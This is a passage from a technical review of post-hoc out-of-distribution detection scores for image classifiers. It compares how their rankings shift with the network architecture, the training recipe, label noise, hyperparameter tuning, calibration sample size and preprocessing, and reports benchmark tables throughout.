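*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested the opposite rule, that scores should detect changed images. It compared 21 scores on eight kinds of changed image, using a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K. The changed images included ImageNet-R, ImageNet-C, images altered to deceive the classifier and images from generative models. The scores' settings had been tuned to detect new classes rather than these changes.

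Both this benchmark and the ImageNet-OOD experiments use ImageNet-R, so the rules can be compared directly. The first column below shows AUROC for rejecting ImageNet-R and accepting ordinary ImageNet-1K photographs. The other columns come from the ImageNet-OOD experiments, where ImageNet-R provides the familiar classes and ImageNet-OOD provides the new ones.

| Score | Reject all of ImageNet-R | Accept all of ImageNet-R | Accept correctly labelled ImageNet-R |
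|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.5 | **48.0** | **76.1** |
| Maximum logit | 86.7 | 40.4 | 68.9 |
| Energy | 87.0 | 38.9 | 66.4 |
| ReAct | 86.0 | 35.0 | 47.9 |
| ViM | **87.9** | 35.9 | 67.1 |
| Nearest neighbours | 87.6 | 36.9 | 52.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 69.8 | 37.8 | 58.4 |

Energy leads MSP by 6.5 points when renditions must be rejected and trails it by 9.1 when they must be accepted. ViM has the best result in the first column and the second-worst in the next, both because it gives cartoons and paintings low scores. Mahalanobis distance does poorly in all three columns, so the rankings do not reverse exactly. The first column comes from one network and the other two are averages over 13, so small differences between scores mean little.

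Averaged over all eight sets, MSP had an AUROC of 68.0%, energy 69.0%, ViM 69.8% and ASH 70.4%. Mondal and colleagues' method, which reshapes each feature with a tuned function before computing the energy score, came second with 71.2%. MSP with rescaled logits came first with 71.7%, but that result is hard to explain. It normally ranks images in nearly the same order as ordinary MSP or the maximum logit, yet on images from one generative model it had an AUROC of 61.6% while both of those had about 42%.

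It is also unclear whether a detector should reject some of these sets. ImageNet-V2 is a newly collected set of photographs of the same classes as ImageNet. Most scores had an AUROC between 54% and 59% on it, which is poor if the photographs count as out-of-distribution but close to the ideal 50% if they count as familiar. On another set, which contains photographs with several correct labels, MSP had the highest AUROC of all 21 scores, 70.1%. MSP is sensitive to a second correct label, which is a weakness in multi-label classification but counts as successful detection here.

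Karmacharya and colleagues (2026) likewise count ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-ES as images to reject. Baek and colleagues, who created ImageNet-ES, had earlier used it to test failure detection, where a score should keep the images that the model classifies correctly. A score that rejects every ImageNet-ES image would therefore handle that dataset perfectly in the 2026 test but wrongly reject every correctly classified image in the earlier one.

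SAID trains sparse autoencoders on several layers of the classifier. These are small networks that re-express a layer's activations using a limited number of active features. SAID compares an image's active features with the average for its predicted class, and its score is the mean similarity across layers. On both a vision transformer and a ResNet-50, it had the best average AUROC for new classes and for changed images among the eight scores compared, which did not include MSP.

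Corrupted images were easier to distinguish from ordinary photographs in the transformer's earlier layers than in its last one, where the two largely overlapped. Karmacharya and colleagues treat this overlap as a loss of useful information. Under full-spectrum detection it would be an advantage, because corruption should not affect the decision and the last layer is less sensitive to it.

### Changing the new classes as well

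In the ImageNet-R comparison, the familiar classes appear as renditions and the new ones as ordinary photographs. This is useful for exposing reliance on style, but a deployed system is unlikely to encounter such a split. For example, fog in front of a car's camera blurs both familiar and new types of vehicle.

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, tested this situation by applying the same 15 kinds of corruption, at the highest severity, to both ID and OOD images, so style alone could not separate them. A score had to accept the corrupted ID images and reject the corrupted images of new classes, as in the last row of the dog and apple example.

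Existing scores still became worse. On an ImageNet-1K network, methods that compare an image with statistics from the training set, such as Mahalanobis distance, ViM and nearest neighbours, fell to an AUROC of about 50%. This is probably because corruption moves images of both known and new classes far from the clean training features, which hides the smaller difference between the two groups.

Lee and colleagues could still separate the corrupted ID and OOD images well using their positions along a line between the two groups' average features. Computing those averages requires knowing which images are OOD, so their method, DART, estimates the line from unlabelled test images. It first guesses the two groups using MSP, then updates their averages as more images arrive. On the corrupted ImageNet benchmark, its AUROC was at least nine points higher than that of any existing method they compared.

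DART keeps the classifier frozen, but it needs batches of images from the same conditions, whereas ordinary post-hoc scores can be computed for one image at a time. Each batch in the main tests had equal numbers of ID and OOD images, a much higher share of images from new classes than many systems would receive.

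## Choosing the classifiers

Changing a network's architecture (the arrangement of its layers) or its training (the images, labels and procedure that set its weights) can reorder the scores and change which one is best, even when the test images stay the same. Many comparisons use very few networks. The OpenOOD results for ImageNet-1K, for example, all come from one ResNet-50.

### Seven scores on five networks

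Yang and colleagues compared their score, CORE, with 16 other post-hoc scores on two networks trained on CIFAR-100 and three trained on ImageNet-1K. The table gives AUROC in percent for seven of those scores, averaged over eight OOD datasets, with the highest of the seven in each column in bold. The first three networks are convolutional, and ViT-B/16 and Swin-B are transformers.

| Score | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | Swin-B, ImageNet |
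|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 78.2 | 74.4 | 78.8 | 79.9 | 85.0 |
| Maximum logit | 80.2 | 77.2 | 82.2 | 80.4 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 80.3 | 77.2 | 82.0 | 79.3 | 84.0 |
| GradNorm | 70.3 | 50.2 | 81.7 | 51.8 | 39.3 |
| ReAct | 80.4 | 75.9 | **86.2** | **81.8** | 86.7 |
| ASH | **80.8** | 77.4 | 83.7 | 36.8 | 53.4 |
| ViM | 80.3 | **78.5** | 82.4 | 77.4 | **89.6** |

The three ImageNet networks were tested on the same OOD images, but GradNorm fell from 81.7% on ResNet-50 to 39.3% on Swin-B, well below chance. ASH fell from 83.7% on ResNet-50 to 53.4% on Swin-B and 36.8% on ViT-B/16. Both scores depend on patterns in ResNet-50's features that these transformers don't share.

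MSP ranked last of the seven scores on ResNet-50 and third on ViT-B/16, although its AUROC differed by only about one point between the two networks. It rose in the ranking because ASH, ViM, energy and GradNorm all did worse on the transformer than on ResNet-50.

GradNorm also performed much worse with one convolutional network than with another. On CIFAR-100, its AUROC was 70.3% with the ResNet-18 and 50.2%, about chance, with the WideResNet. The networks differed in training as well as architecture, because the WideResNet was trained on images processed with AugMix, which blends several altered versions of each image.

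Yang and colleagues tested their own method, CORE, which had the highest average AUROC over the five networks, 84.9%. It also had the highest AUROC on each of the three ImageNet networks, though SCALE tied it at 86.7% on ResNet-50. ComboOOD scored more than four points higher than CORE on both CIFAR-100 networks, but only 71.2% on ViT-B/16.

The claim that CORE is the most robust score is less well supported. Mahalanobis distance on features scaled to unit length averaged 83.6%, and its worst result on any of the five networks was 80.9%, slightly better than CORE's 80.8%. Without the scaling, Mahalanobis distance ranged from 63.6% to 87.9%.

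Some of the failures in the full comparison have another cause, a small sample of training images. For ImageNet, Yang and colleagues gave every score that needs training images only about 1% of them, or 13 per class. On ViT-B/16, the nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 44.8% with this sample, 37.0% with 10% of the training set, and 77.8% with all of it. GradNorm and ASH use no training images, so a small sample cannot explain their failures.

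### One architecture and 56 training recipes

Researchers can also keep the architecture fixed and vary the training. *One Model, Many Behaviors* tests 21 scores on 56 ResNet-50s, all trained on ImageNet-1K. One network was trained with the original procedure. Others were trained on images altered to fool them (adversarial training), on blended or distorted images, or with newer recipes designed to raise accuracy. Some learned to match different views of the same image before learning the classes.

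The eight OOD sets were the five that OpenOOD uses for ImageNet-1K, plus handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, and NINCO's artificial images. The researchers retuned the settings for each network on held-out images, so settings chosen for the original ResNet-50 cannot explain the differences.

Four of the networks show how much training can matter. MixUp trains on averages of two images and their labels, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another and divides the label accordingly. TorchVision 2 is a newer recipe that combines both with other techniques. The table gives, in percent, each network's accuracy and its FPR95 for two scores with iNaturalist photographs as OOD data.

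| Training | Accuracy | Maximum logit, FPR95 | ReAct, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2 | 30.6 | 16.8 |
| MixUp | 77.6 | 57.7 | 40.5 |
| CutMix | 78.6 | 70.9 | 58.5 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9 | 77.5 | 88.6 |

ReAct accepts about half as many OOD images as the maximum logit does when the classifier is trained with the original recipe, but more than the maximum logit does when it is trained with TorchVision 2. The TorchVision 2 classifier is the most accurate of the four, but both scores detect OOD images poorly on it, and worse than on the other three.

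According to the supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors*, the newer training recipes compress the features. Feature vectors are on average 2.9 times as long with the original training as with TorchVision 2. Under the newer recipes, the largest logits of ID images also fall into a narrower range and overlap more with those of OOD images. ReAct was designed to correct a pattern of unusually large activations, and the newer recipes change that pattern.

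A score's average over many networks can hide such reversals. Suppose score P has an AUROC of 90% on one network and 70% on another, while score Q has 70% and 90%. Each score averages 80% over the two networks, and each network averages 80% over the two scores. Predicting whether the AUROC will be 90% or 70% requires knowing both the score and the network, a dependence that statisticians call an interaction.

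The researchers divided the variation in AUROC across all their tests in this way. The choice of score alone accounted for 7% and the choice of network alone for 10%, but their interaction accounted for 21%. The kind of OOD image accounted for the largest share, 34%. When the researchers left out the near-OOD sets, on which most scores do badly, the interaction's share rose to about a third.

SCALE had the best average rank over the 56 networks, 5.15 out of 21, and MSP was among the lower-ranked scores. However, SCALE, ASH and ReAct all had their best or nearly best results on the original ResNet-50, where researchers usually develop and test such methods. Their results varied a great deal on the other networks.

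Other scores were steadier. GRAM compares correlations between activations at several layers with the range found in training images, and its average AUROC over the 56 networks was 1.7 points below its result on the original. Its average rank was 6.54, not far behind SCALE's. fDBD measures how far an image's features are from the boundaries between classes, and its average AUROC dropped by 2.2 points.

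SCALE's lead also depends on which networks the study included. Fifteen of the 56 used adversarial training, but the attack strength was zero for one of these and tiny for several others. Four of the fifteen are within one point of the original ResNet-50 in both accuracy and average AUROC, so a score that works well on the original has much the same success counted several times. Only ten networks used the newer recipes for higher accuracy, so the average rank is a poor guide for someone whose classifier was trained with one of those recipes.

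### Accuracy and detection

Among the 56 ResNet-50s, average OOD detection improved with accuracy up to the level of the original network and then declined slightly, although researchers have often assumed that a more accurate classifier makes detection easier. The original network had an AUROC of 89.1%, averaged over all scores. The least accurate network, which was trained against strong attacks and classified 54.6% of ID images correctly, averaged 70.6%, and the most accurate, TorchVision 2, averaged 74.3%.

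AUROC does not consistently decline as accuracy rises above that of the original network. Spearman's rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC (1 when two orders agree completely, near 0 when they are unrelated) was 0.38 up to the original network's accuracy and −0.08 above it. AugMix training raised accuracy to 77.6% and average AUROC to 89.7%.

Two training recipes from timm, a library of image models, produced networks with the same accuracy (80.1%) but average AUROCs of 84.7% and 75.7%. In a preliminary check on four vision transformers, higher accuracy also came without better detection.

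Accuracy matters more for some scores than for others, because scores differ in how they rate misclassified ID images. The table gives AUROC in percent for three scores, summarised over the 56 networks and all kinds of OOD image.

| Pairs compared | MSP | Nearest neighbours | GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ID above OOD | 90.7 | 89.1 | 89.7 |
| Misclassified ID above OOD | 67.7 | 84.0 | 89.7 |
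| Correct ID above misclassified ID | 84.8 | 63.2 | 50.0 |

MSP has the highest AUROC of the three for separating correctly classified images from OOD ones. But for a network with 76% accuracy, weighting the first two rows by the shares of correct and incorrect labels gives about 85% for MSP, 88% for nearest neighbours and 90% for GRAM. MSP therefore comes last in the usual test, although it is the best at separating correct labels from wrong ones. GRAM does no better than chance at separating those.

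### Wrong labels in the training set

In *A noisy elephant in the room*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024) studied classifiers trained on unreliable labels. They used four sets of images with clean labels and six versions with real human or web-collected errors. For each of the six, they also made two artificial versions with the same share of wrong labels. In one, every image was equally likely to have a wrong label, and in the other, the errors followed the real pattern of confusion between classes.

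They trained three architectures on each of these 22 label sets: a ResNet-18, a small transformer and an MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolutions nor attention. They trained each combination three times and saved two versions from each run, which gave 396 classifiers. They tested 20 post-hoc scores on each classifier and took the median AUROC over seven OOD datasets.

Even when 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, the median AUROC across all the models fell by more than five points. The table shows the best result for each of eight scores, in percent, with clean labels and with the worst human labels. Clothing1M consists of clothing photographs from shopping websites.

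| Score | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 40% wrong | Clothing1M, clean | Clothing1M, 38% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 91.3 | 82.5 | 77.6 | 66.0 |
| Maximum logit | 91.3 | 83.5 | 83.3 | 72.8 |
| Energy | 91.3 | 83.0 | 85.2 | 76.3 |
| GradNorm | 86.2 | 84.1 | 79.7 | 75.3 |
| ASH | 88.3 | 85.3 | 81.5 | 74.9 |
| ViM | 95.7 | 86.3 | 89.0 | 83.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 96.1 | 86.7 | 87.1 | 91.0 |
| GRAM | 94.5 | 88.6 | 91.0 | 89.1 |

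On CIFAR-10 with clean labels, GradNorm trailed MSP by five points and ASH by three. When 40% of the labels were wrong, both beat MSP. Scores based on distances between features performed best overall, probably because they depend less on the label the classifier predicts.

These figures are optimistic because, for each score and label set, they come from the trained network with the highest test result. Two numbers in the same column may therefore belong to different networks. The choice of network mattered especially for GRAM, which did best on ResNet-18 but often fell below 50% on the other two architectures, so someone who already has a transformer cannot count on GRAM's results in the table.

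MSP's AUROC was more closely tied to classifier accuracy than any other score's. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues explain that MSP separated misclassified ID images from OOD images about as well as chance, however accurate the classifier was. If MSP's AUROC is 90% for correctly classified images and 50% for misclassified ones, its overall AUROC is 88% for a classifier with 95% accuracy and 74% for one with 60% accuracy, even though MSP does equally well on each group in both cases. Some of the apparent benefit of a more accurate classifier therefore comes from having fewer misclassified images in the ID test set.

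With the same share of wrong labels, the three kinds of error led to similar accuracy, but uniformly random errors harmed detection most. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues suggest that when errors cluster in particular classes or images, a network can learn to have low confidence on those and stay confident about the rest. Random errors have no such pattern to learn, so the network's confidence drops on all familiar images.

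Even the choice of when to stop training can affect a comparison. Each run had two saved versions, one with the best accuracy on held-out clean images and one from the end of training. Almost all the scores did better on the earlier version.

### Twenty-two scores at three distances

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, varied the architecture, the training and the OOD images together. Their 2026 revision covers 22 scores, most of them post-hoc. They trained one of their two main networks, the convolutional VGG-13, from scratch with three methods, and fine-tuned the other, a pretrained vision transformer. The training sets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 groups, and Tiny ImageNet.

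They measured how far each OOD dataset was from the training set instead of judging it by eye. They passed the images through CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, and computed four distances for each OOD dataset. Two compare the overall distributions of CLIP's features, one compares images with the average image features of each class, and one compares images with the class names. A clustering algorithm then sorted the datasets into near, middle and far groups.

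The groups depend on the training set. House numbers fall in the middle group for the CIFAR training sets and in the far group for Tiny ImageNet. Different versions of CLIP mostly agreed on the order of the datasets, but a particular classifier may still easily tell apart images that CLIP places close together.

Like Jaeger and colleagues in FD-Shifts, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared OOD images from new classes only with correctly classified ID images. They tested the detection of misclassified images separately, using only ID images. They evaluated the scores with AURC and AUGRC and reported groups of scores that did not differ significantly from the best one.

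Several of the leading scores need a short description:

- GEN is a form of entropy computed from the softmax probabilities, so it uses the same information as MSP but more than the largest value.
- CTM is the cosine similarity between an image's features and a class's average features.
- PCA reconstruction error measures how much of an image's features disappears when one keeps only the main directions of the training features. The kernel version allows curved structure.
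- The residual score uses ViM's residual without the logits.
- pNML measures how easily the last layer could fit any label to the image.

The table lists the scores that appeared most often in the leading groups.

| Images to reject | VGG-13 | Fine-tuned vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified ID images | GEN, MSP, learned confidence | GEN, MSP |
| Near new classes | Energy, maximum logit, often NNGuide | Varied, including ViM, PCA reconstruction error and maximum logit |
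| New classes at middle distance | CTM, fDBD, energy | Kernel PCA reconstruction error |
| Far new classes | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | pNML, residual, ViM |

MSP and other probability-based scores performed best on misclassified ID images for both architectures, which agrees with the earlier results on failure detection. They did not perform best on new classes at any distance. MSP's tendency to reject misclassified ID images cannot explain this, because those images were removed.

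This limits the claim that MSP is the strongest score overall. On the 13 ImageNet networks tested with ImageNet-OOD, MSP was slightly better than the maximum logit at separating correctly labelled images from new classes. On VGG-13, the maximum logit and energy did better in the near group. The two studies used different networks, and the VGG-13 study used much smaller images. It also included a resized version of LSUN, of the kind OpenOOD excluded for visible artefacts, so some of the gains in that study may come from detecting differences in image processing. MSP's advantage for misclassified images is better supported than any general advantage for new classes.

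Even within VGG-13, the training method affected which scores performed best. One method, Deep Gamblers, adds an extra output that lets the network abstain from choosing a class during training. With Deep Gamblers, Mahalanobis distance and the residual score were also among the top scores for far new classes, where CTM and fDBD otherwise dominated.

The number of distance groups also affected the results. On CIFAR-100 with the transformer, eight scores tied on the far images when the images were divided only into near and far. With three groups, kernel PCA reconstruction error was the only top score in the middle group, and the residual score and ViM led the far group. Changing the measure made less difference. In 83% of the 48 comparisons with new classes, the best score by AUGRC was still among the top scores by FPR95.

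### Neural collapse

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured a pattern called neural collapse to explain why the best score differs between networks. When an image classifier trains for a long time, the features of each class's training images tend to gather around one point, the class mean. The class means also spread out evenly, and the last layer's weights for each class end up pointing in the same direction as that class's mean.

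With three classes and two features, the class means form an equilateral triangle. If its centre is at (0, 0), the corners might be at (0, 2), (−1.73, −1) and (1.73, −1). Every training image of a cat would be at or near one corner, every truck near the second and every airplane near the third. The weights for each class would form an arrow from the centre towards its corner. Four classes would form a regular tetrahedron, and more classes need more dimensions.

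Real networks reach this state only partly, so the study used eight measurements of how close each one comes. One compares the variation within classes with the variation between them. Six measure how equal the lengths and angles are, three for the class means and three for the weights. The last measures the mismatch between the weights and the means, where 0 is perfect agreement. The VGG-13 networks averaged between 0.03 and 0.13 on this last measurement, depending on the training set, and the vision transformers between 0.85 and 1.27.

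Collapse could favour one score over another. In a strongly collapsed network, for example, familiar cats might have a cosine similarity of 0.98 or more with the cat mean, so CTM would detect an unfamiliar animal with a similarity of 0.90. In a weakly collapsed network, familiar cats might range from 0.75 to 1, and CTM would not distinguish the same animal from them. However, that network's features contain more variation beyond the class means, which a score based on reconstruction error can use.

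This fits the results, where CTM did well on VGG-13 and reconstruction scores did well on the transformers. But the networks also differ in architecture and pretraining, so the comparison alone can't show that collapse is the reason.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier therefore also compared networks within each type, to see whether the 22 scores ranked similarly on networks with similar collapse measurements. The correlation was 0.37, 0.62 and 0.63 for the three ways of training VGG-13, and 0.70 for the transformers. It remained between 0.32 and 0.59 after they allowed for differences in performance on ID images, so differences in how well the networks had learned their task don't fully explain it.

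The association still doesn't prove a cause. The study did not test for one directly by training networks to different degrees of collapse and checking whether the best scores change as expected. Its measurements also come from training images, and earlier work found that collapse often doesn't extend to test images.

Pasarkar and Dieng point out that a detector designed around neural collapse can do worse on a ready-made classifier that doesn't have it.

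The study also tested a change to the features themselves, keeping only their main directions and recomputing the scores. On VGG-13, using one set of directions for all classes improved Mahalanobis distance in 50 of 64 comparisons, but using separate directions for the predicted class made CTM significantly worse. On the transformers, directions for the predicted class improved GradNorm in 25 of 32 comparisons. Like the choice of score, this filtering can therefore help on one network and harm on another.

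### Predicting a shortlist from the network

If collapse measurements are related to rankings, they might help a user choose a score without any OOD images. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier built a predictor to test this. For each of the 22 scores, a logistic regression uses a network's eight measurements to estimate the probability that the score will be among the leaders. The predictor shortlists every score with an estimated probability of at least one half.

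They fitted the predictor on VGG-13 networks and applied it unchanged to ResNet-18 networks trained on the same datasets. They judged a shortlist by its regret, the gap in AUGRC between the best score on the shortlist and the best of all 22. The regret is zero if the shortlist includes the best score overall. If the best score overall has an AUGRC of 20 and the best on the shortlist has 21, the regret is 1.

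The table compares the average regret of the predicted shortlist, the best single score used on every network (CTM), and random shortlists of the same size.

| OOD images | Predicted shortlist | Always CTM | Random shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.93 | 2.08 | 1.46 |
| Middle | 0.88 | 3.56 | 1.38 |
| Far | 0.50 | 2.57 | 1.43 |

The predicted shortlist cut regret by 55% for near images, 75% for middle ones and 80% for far ones, compared with always using CTM. The shortlists had an advantage because they contained about eight scores on average, and regret counts only the best of them. Random shortlists, which have the same advantage, also beat CTM by a wide margin. Compared with random shortlists, the predictor cut regret by about 36%, 36% and 65%, which is a fairer measure of what the collapse measurements contributed.

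A user would still have to pick one of the eight scores, and the regret figures are calculated as if the user always picks the best one. The predictor also standardises the measurements within each architecture, so it requires a collection of similar classifiers, not just the one in use. When the researchers restricted the choice to scores computed from logits or probabilities, the predicted shortlists were no better than random ones.

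So far, the measurements have helped to choose scores only for networks closely related to the convolutional networks used to build the predictor. On 47 ImageNet models and on fine-tuned vision transformers, the predicted shortlists had about the same regret as random shortlists of the same size. Fitting the predictor on other vision transformers did not solve the problem.

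## Tuning and implementation

Two researchers can run the same score on the same classifier and images and report different results, because the score's name doesn't specify many of the choices involved. The table lists the main ones.

| What to fix | Example | Sign of a poor choice |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters | The percentile at which ASH prunes activations | A modified energy score falls far below plain energy |
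| Data for choosing them | Held-out images from one OOD dataset | The score does well only on test images from that source |
| Calibration samples | Training images stored for nearest neighbours | AUROC changes sharply as the sample grows |
| Feature layer | Features before or after the last normalisation | Applying the last layer to the features does not reproduce the logits |
| Preprocessing | Resizing and colour scaling | Accuracy is below the published figure, or one resized OOD set is suspiciously easy |
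| Number format | 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic | Many images tie at a probability of exactly 1.0 |

### Hyperparameters and search ranges

A hyperparameter is a number someone must choose before running a score. Some scores have many more settings to try than others. *One Model, Many Behaviors* tested seven percentiles each for ASH and SCALE, eight combinations of temperature and image change for ODIN, and 42 combinations for GEN. MSP, the maximum logit and energy had nothing to adjust.

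Changing one hyperparameter can reverse a ranking. Suppose two images have four activations each, and the logit is the sum of an image's activations. SCALE multiplies the activations by e^r, where r is the sum of all four divided by the sum of those above the threshold.

| | Familiar image | Unfamiliar image |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 4.1, 3.9, 1, 1 | 5, 2, 2, 1 |
| Unmodified logit | 10 | 10 |
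| SCALE, top quarter above the threshold | 114.6 | 73.9 |
| SCALE, top half above the threshold | 34.9 | 41.7 |

With the higher threshold, r is 10/4.1 for the familiar image and 10/5 for the unfamiliar one, so the familiar image scores higher. With the lower threshold, the values are 10/8 and 10/7, so the unfamiliar image scores higher.

The range of settings searched also matters. Guglielmo and Masana tuned ASH-P, the version that only prunes, on held-out OOD images, but its AUROC on the transformer ViT-B/16 was still only 22.3%, compared with 72.4% for plain energy. Pruning at a percentile close to zero removes almost nothing and gives nearly the plain energy score, so either the search left out such light pruning or the validation images were badly misleading. The range in *One Model, Many Behaviors* starts at the 65th percentile, so tuning cannot turn ASH off. Every ODIN setting in that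 paper's range changes the image, so tuning cannot reduce ODIN to plain MSP.

AdaSCALE, a later version of SCALE, sets the percentile separately for each image, based on how much a small change to the image alters the network's activations. In Guglielmo and Masana's comparison, one AdaSCALE variant reached an AUROC of 82.4% on ViT-B/16, compared with 68.6% for SCALE. On the CIFAR-10 network it reached 86.7%, below plain energy's 90.0%.

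### Defaults, familiar images and held-out OOD images

The simplest policy is to use the settings from a score's original paper. This requires no tuning and is easy to repeat, but those settings may not suit a different network. *One Model, Many Behaviors* retuned every score for each network because default settings typically suit an ordinary training recipe and could bias a comparison across recipes.

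A second policy is to choose settings using ID data alone. Temperature scaling, for example, divides the logits by a constant before computing MSP. The constant is fitted so that the softmax probabilities match the labels of held-out ID images as well as possible. In the OpenOOD tests by Zhang and colleagues, this version beat ordinary MSP on all eight groups of OOD images. The gain was only 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 near-OOD, but 2.3 points on ImageNet-1K far-OOD, where AUROC rose from 85.2% to 87.6%. MSP therefore has a tunable setting, the temperature, which the usual version fixes at 1.

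ID data cannot show directly which setting detects OOD images best. Temperature scaling is fitted to make probabilities accurate, and any improvement in detection is a side effect. A pruning percentile has no equally obvious target to fit. Ranked Activation Shift avoids the problem because it has no hyperparameter. Guglielmo and Masana could estimate its reference profile from a few images, including unlabelled ones not seen in training.

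The third policy, tuning on held-out OOD images, measures detection directly, but the best setting for those images may not be the best for other OOD images.

### OpenOOD's validation protocol

OpenOOD follows the third policy. For the two CIFAR training sets, Zhang and colleagues set aside 1,000 ID test images and 1,000 images from 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet. For ImageNet-1K, they set aside 5,000 ID images and 1,763 images from OpenImage-O. The software tries each setting on these validation images and uses the one with the highest AUROC for the final test. No validation OOD class appears in the test, which makes the protocol much stricter than the earlier practice of tuning on test images.

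The out-of-distribution data used for tuning and testing share some sources, although their classes differ. Tiny ImageNet is also one of the two near-OOD test sets for CIFAR, and OpenImage-O is one of the three far-OOD test sets for ImageNet-1K. A setting can therefore perform best because it suits the style or image processing of a dataset used for both tuning and testing.

Suppose an adjustable score has a setting that reaches 90% on OpenImage-O and 80% on images from any other source, while MSP reaches 82% on both. Validation on OpenImage-O selects this setting. The score then averages 83.3% over the three far-OOD sets, which include OpenImage-O, and leads MSP by 1.3 points, although it trails MSP by two points on images from any other source. MSP cannot gain this way because its temperature is fixed.

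Adjustable scores also have a legitimate advantage, since a user with suitable validation images could tune them too. To separate this advantage from any gain due to tuning on the test's own image sources, a benchmark could choose the settings on images from a source outside the test. It could also tune MSP's temperature in the same search.

### The number of calibration images

Many post-hoc scores need some training images, for example to store as neighbours or to estimate class averages. Yang and colleagues measured how the number of these calibration images affects six methods. The table shows AUROC in percent on their two transformers, averaged over eight OOD sets, using 1%, 10% and 100% of the ImageNet-1K training set for calibration.

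| Method | ViT-B/16: 1% | 10% | 100% | Swin-B: 1% | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 44.8 | 37.0 | 77.8 | 83.6 | 71.4 | 85.9 |
| ComboOOD | 71.2 | 83.2 | 83.7 | 81.7 | 89.7 | 89.9 |
| Mahalanobis, scaled features | 84.1 | 84.8 | 84.8 | 89.3 | 90.1 | 90.2 |
| ViM | 77.4 | 78.0 | 78.1 | 89.6 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| NNGuide | 80.0 | 80.6 | 79.5 | 88.8 | 89.7 | 89.5 |
| CORE | 84.3 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 90.7 | 90.9 | 91.0 |

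On ViT-B/16, MSP scores 79.9% and needs no calibration images. Nearest neighbours does worse than chance with the 1% sample but is only two points below MSP with the full set, so its apparent failure on this network is due to the small sample alone. ComboOOD trails MSP by almost nine points with the 1% sample and leads it by more than three with 10%.

The number of neighbours, k, may explain part of the failure. If k is 50 and each class has only 13 stored images, as in the 1% sample, at least 37 of the 50 nearest neighbours must come from other classes. The distance to the fiftieth neighbour is then a poor measure of how well an image fits its own class. This can't be the whole explanation, because storing 10% of the images gave worse results than storing 1% on both transformers. Yang and colleagues attribute the collapse on ViT-B/16 to hubs.

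CORE is steadier because it estimates only one average direction per class. Its AUROC changed by at most 0.8 points on any of the three ImageNet networks. Mahalanobis distance on scaled features pools all classes into one covariance matrix. Even the 1% sample provides 12,812 images for estimating that matrix, far more than the 768 features of ViT-B/16.

With the 1% sample for ImageNet and the full training set for CIFAR-100, CORE averaged 84.9% over the five networks and ComboOOD averaged 80.5%. With full data for the three ImageNet networks as well, CORE rises to 85.3% and ComboOOD to 85.8%, which puts ComboOOD ahead.

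### Image preprocessing

The same comparison shows the effect of preprocessing. ComboOOD's average is high partly because of the resized version of LSUN, on which it reached 99.0% and 99.7% with the two CIFAR-100 networks, while CORE reached 85.6% and 78.6%. OpenOOD excludes this dataset because of the artefacts in it. Without it, the full-data averages are 85.2% for CORE and 85.0% for ComboOOD, so CORE again leads narrowly.

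Colour scaling is another source of error. Most networks take pixel values that have been scaled by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation. Some published networks, including the WideResNet that Yang and colleagues used, do this scaling internally, so the input will be wrong if the test code does it too. With an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, a pixel of 0.75 should become 1, but scaling it twice gives 2. The scoring code will still run, but checking the classifier's accuracy against its published figure first can reveal the mistake.

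### Feature layers, scaling and network variants

Penultimate features can be hard to identify. A vision transformer splits an image into patches and computes a list of numbers for each one. Some versions add another list, the class token, for the whole image. Yang and colleagues used the class token for ViT-B/16 and the average over patches for Swin-B. A simple check is to multiply the extracted features by the last layer's weights, add its biases and see whether the result matches the network's logits.

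Activations can also be adjusted at earlier layers. Guglielmo and Masana applied Ranked Activation Shift to each layer of three ResNet-18s in turn. An earlier layer clearly beat the penultimate one only on the CIFAR-10 network. Applying the method to several layers at once improved detection on the CIFAR networks but worsened it on an ImageNet ResNet-50.

Researchers may also scale the features to a common length. In Guglielmo and Masana's tests, this cut Mahalanobis distance's FPR95 from 69.5% to 46.2% on a CIFAR-10 network but raised it from 49.5% to 52.0% on a ResNet-50. Yang and colleagues found that scaling instead lowered FPR95 on a ResNet-50, from 83.6% to 58.2%. The two studies used different OOD sets and probably different network weights, and Yang and colleagues had only the 1% sample. A label such as "Mahalanobis distance on ResNet-50" therefore does not identify a specific result.

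Hybrid scores add another choice, which is how to scale the parts being combined. When Yang and colleagues added CORE's two parts without first standardising them, its average AUROC fell from 84.9% to 82.1%. Rescaling each part by its minimum and maximum instead gave 84.7%, so the choice of rescaling method mattered much less than whether the parts were rescaled at all.

Small differences in the network can have similar effects. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023), in *Why Out-of-Distribution detection experiments are not reliable*, argue that subtle experimental details muddle the ranking of detectors. Among other details, they varied the exact architecture, using three variations of ResNet-101 and ResNet-110 convolutional networks. Detection results were unstable across the variations on several measures, including one equivalent to FPR95. Despite their similar names, the standard ResNet-101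 ends in 2,048 features and the standard ResNet-110 in only 64, so estimating the distances or covariances that some scores depend on is a very different problem on each.

### Rounding in the softmax

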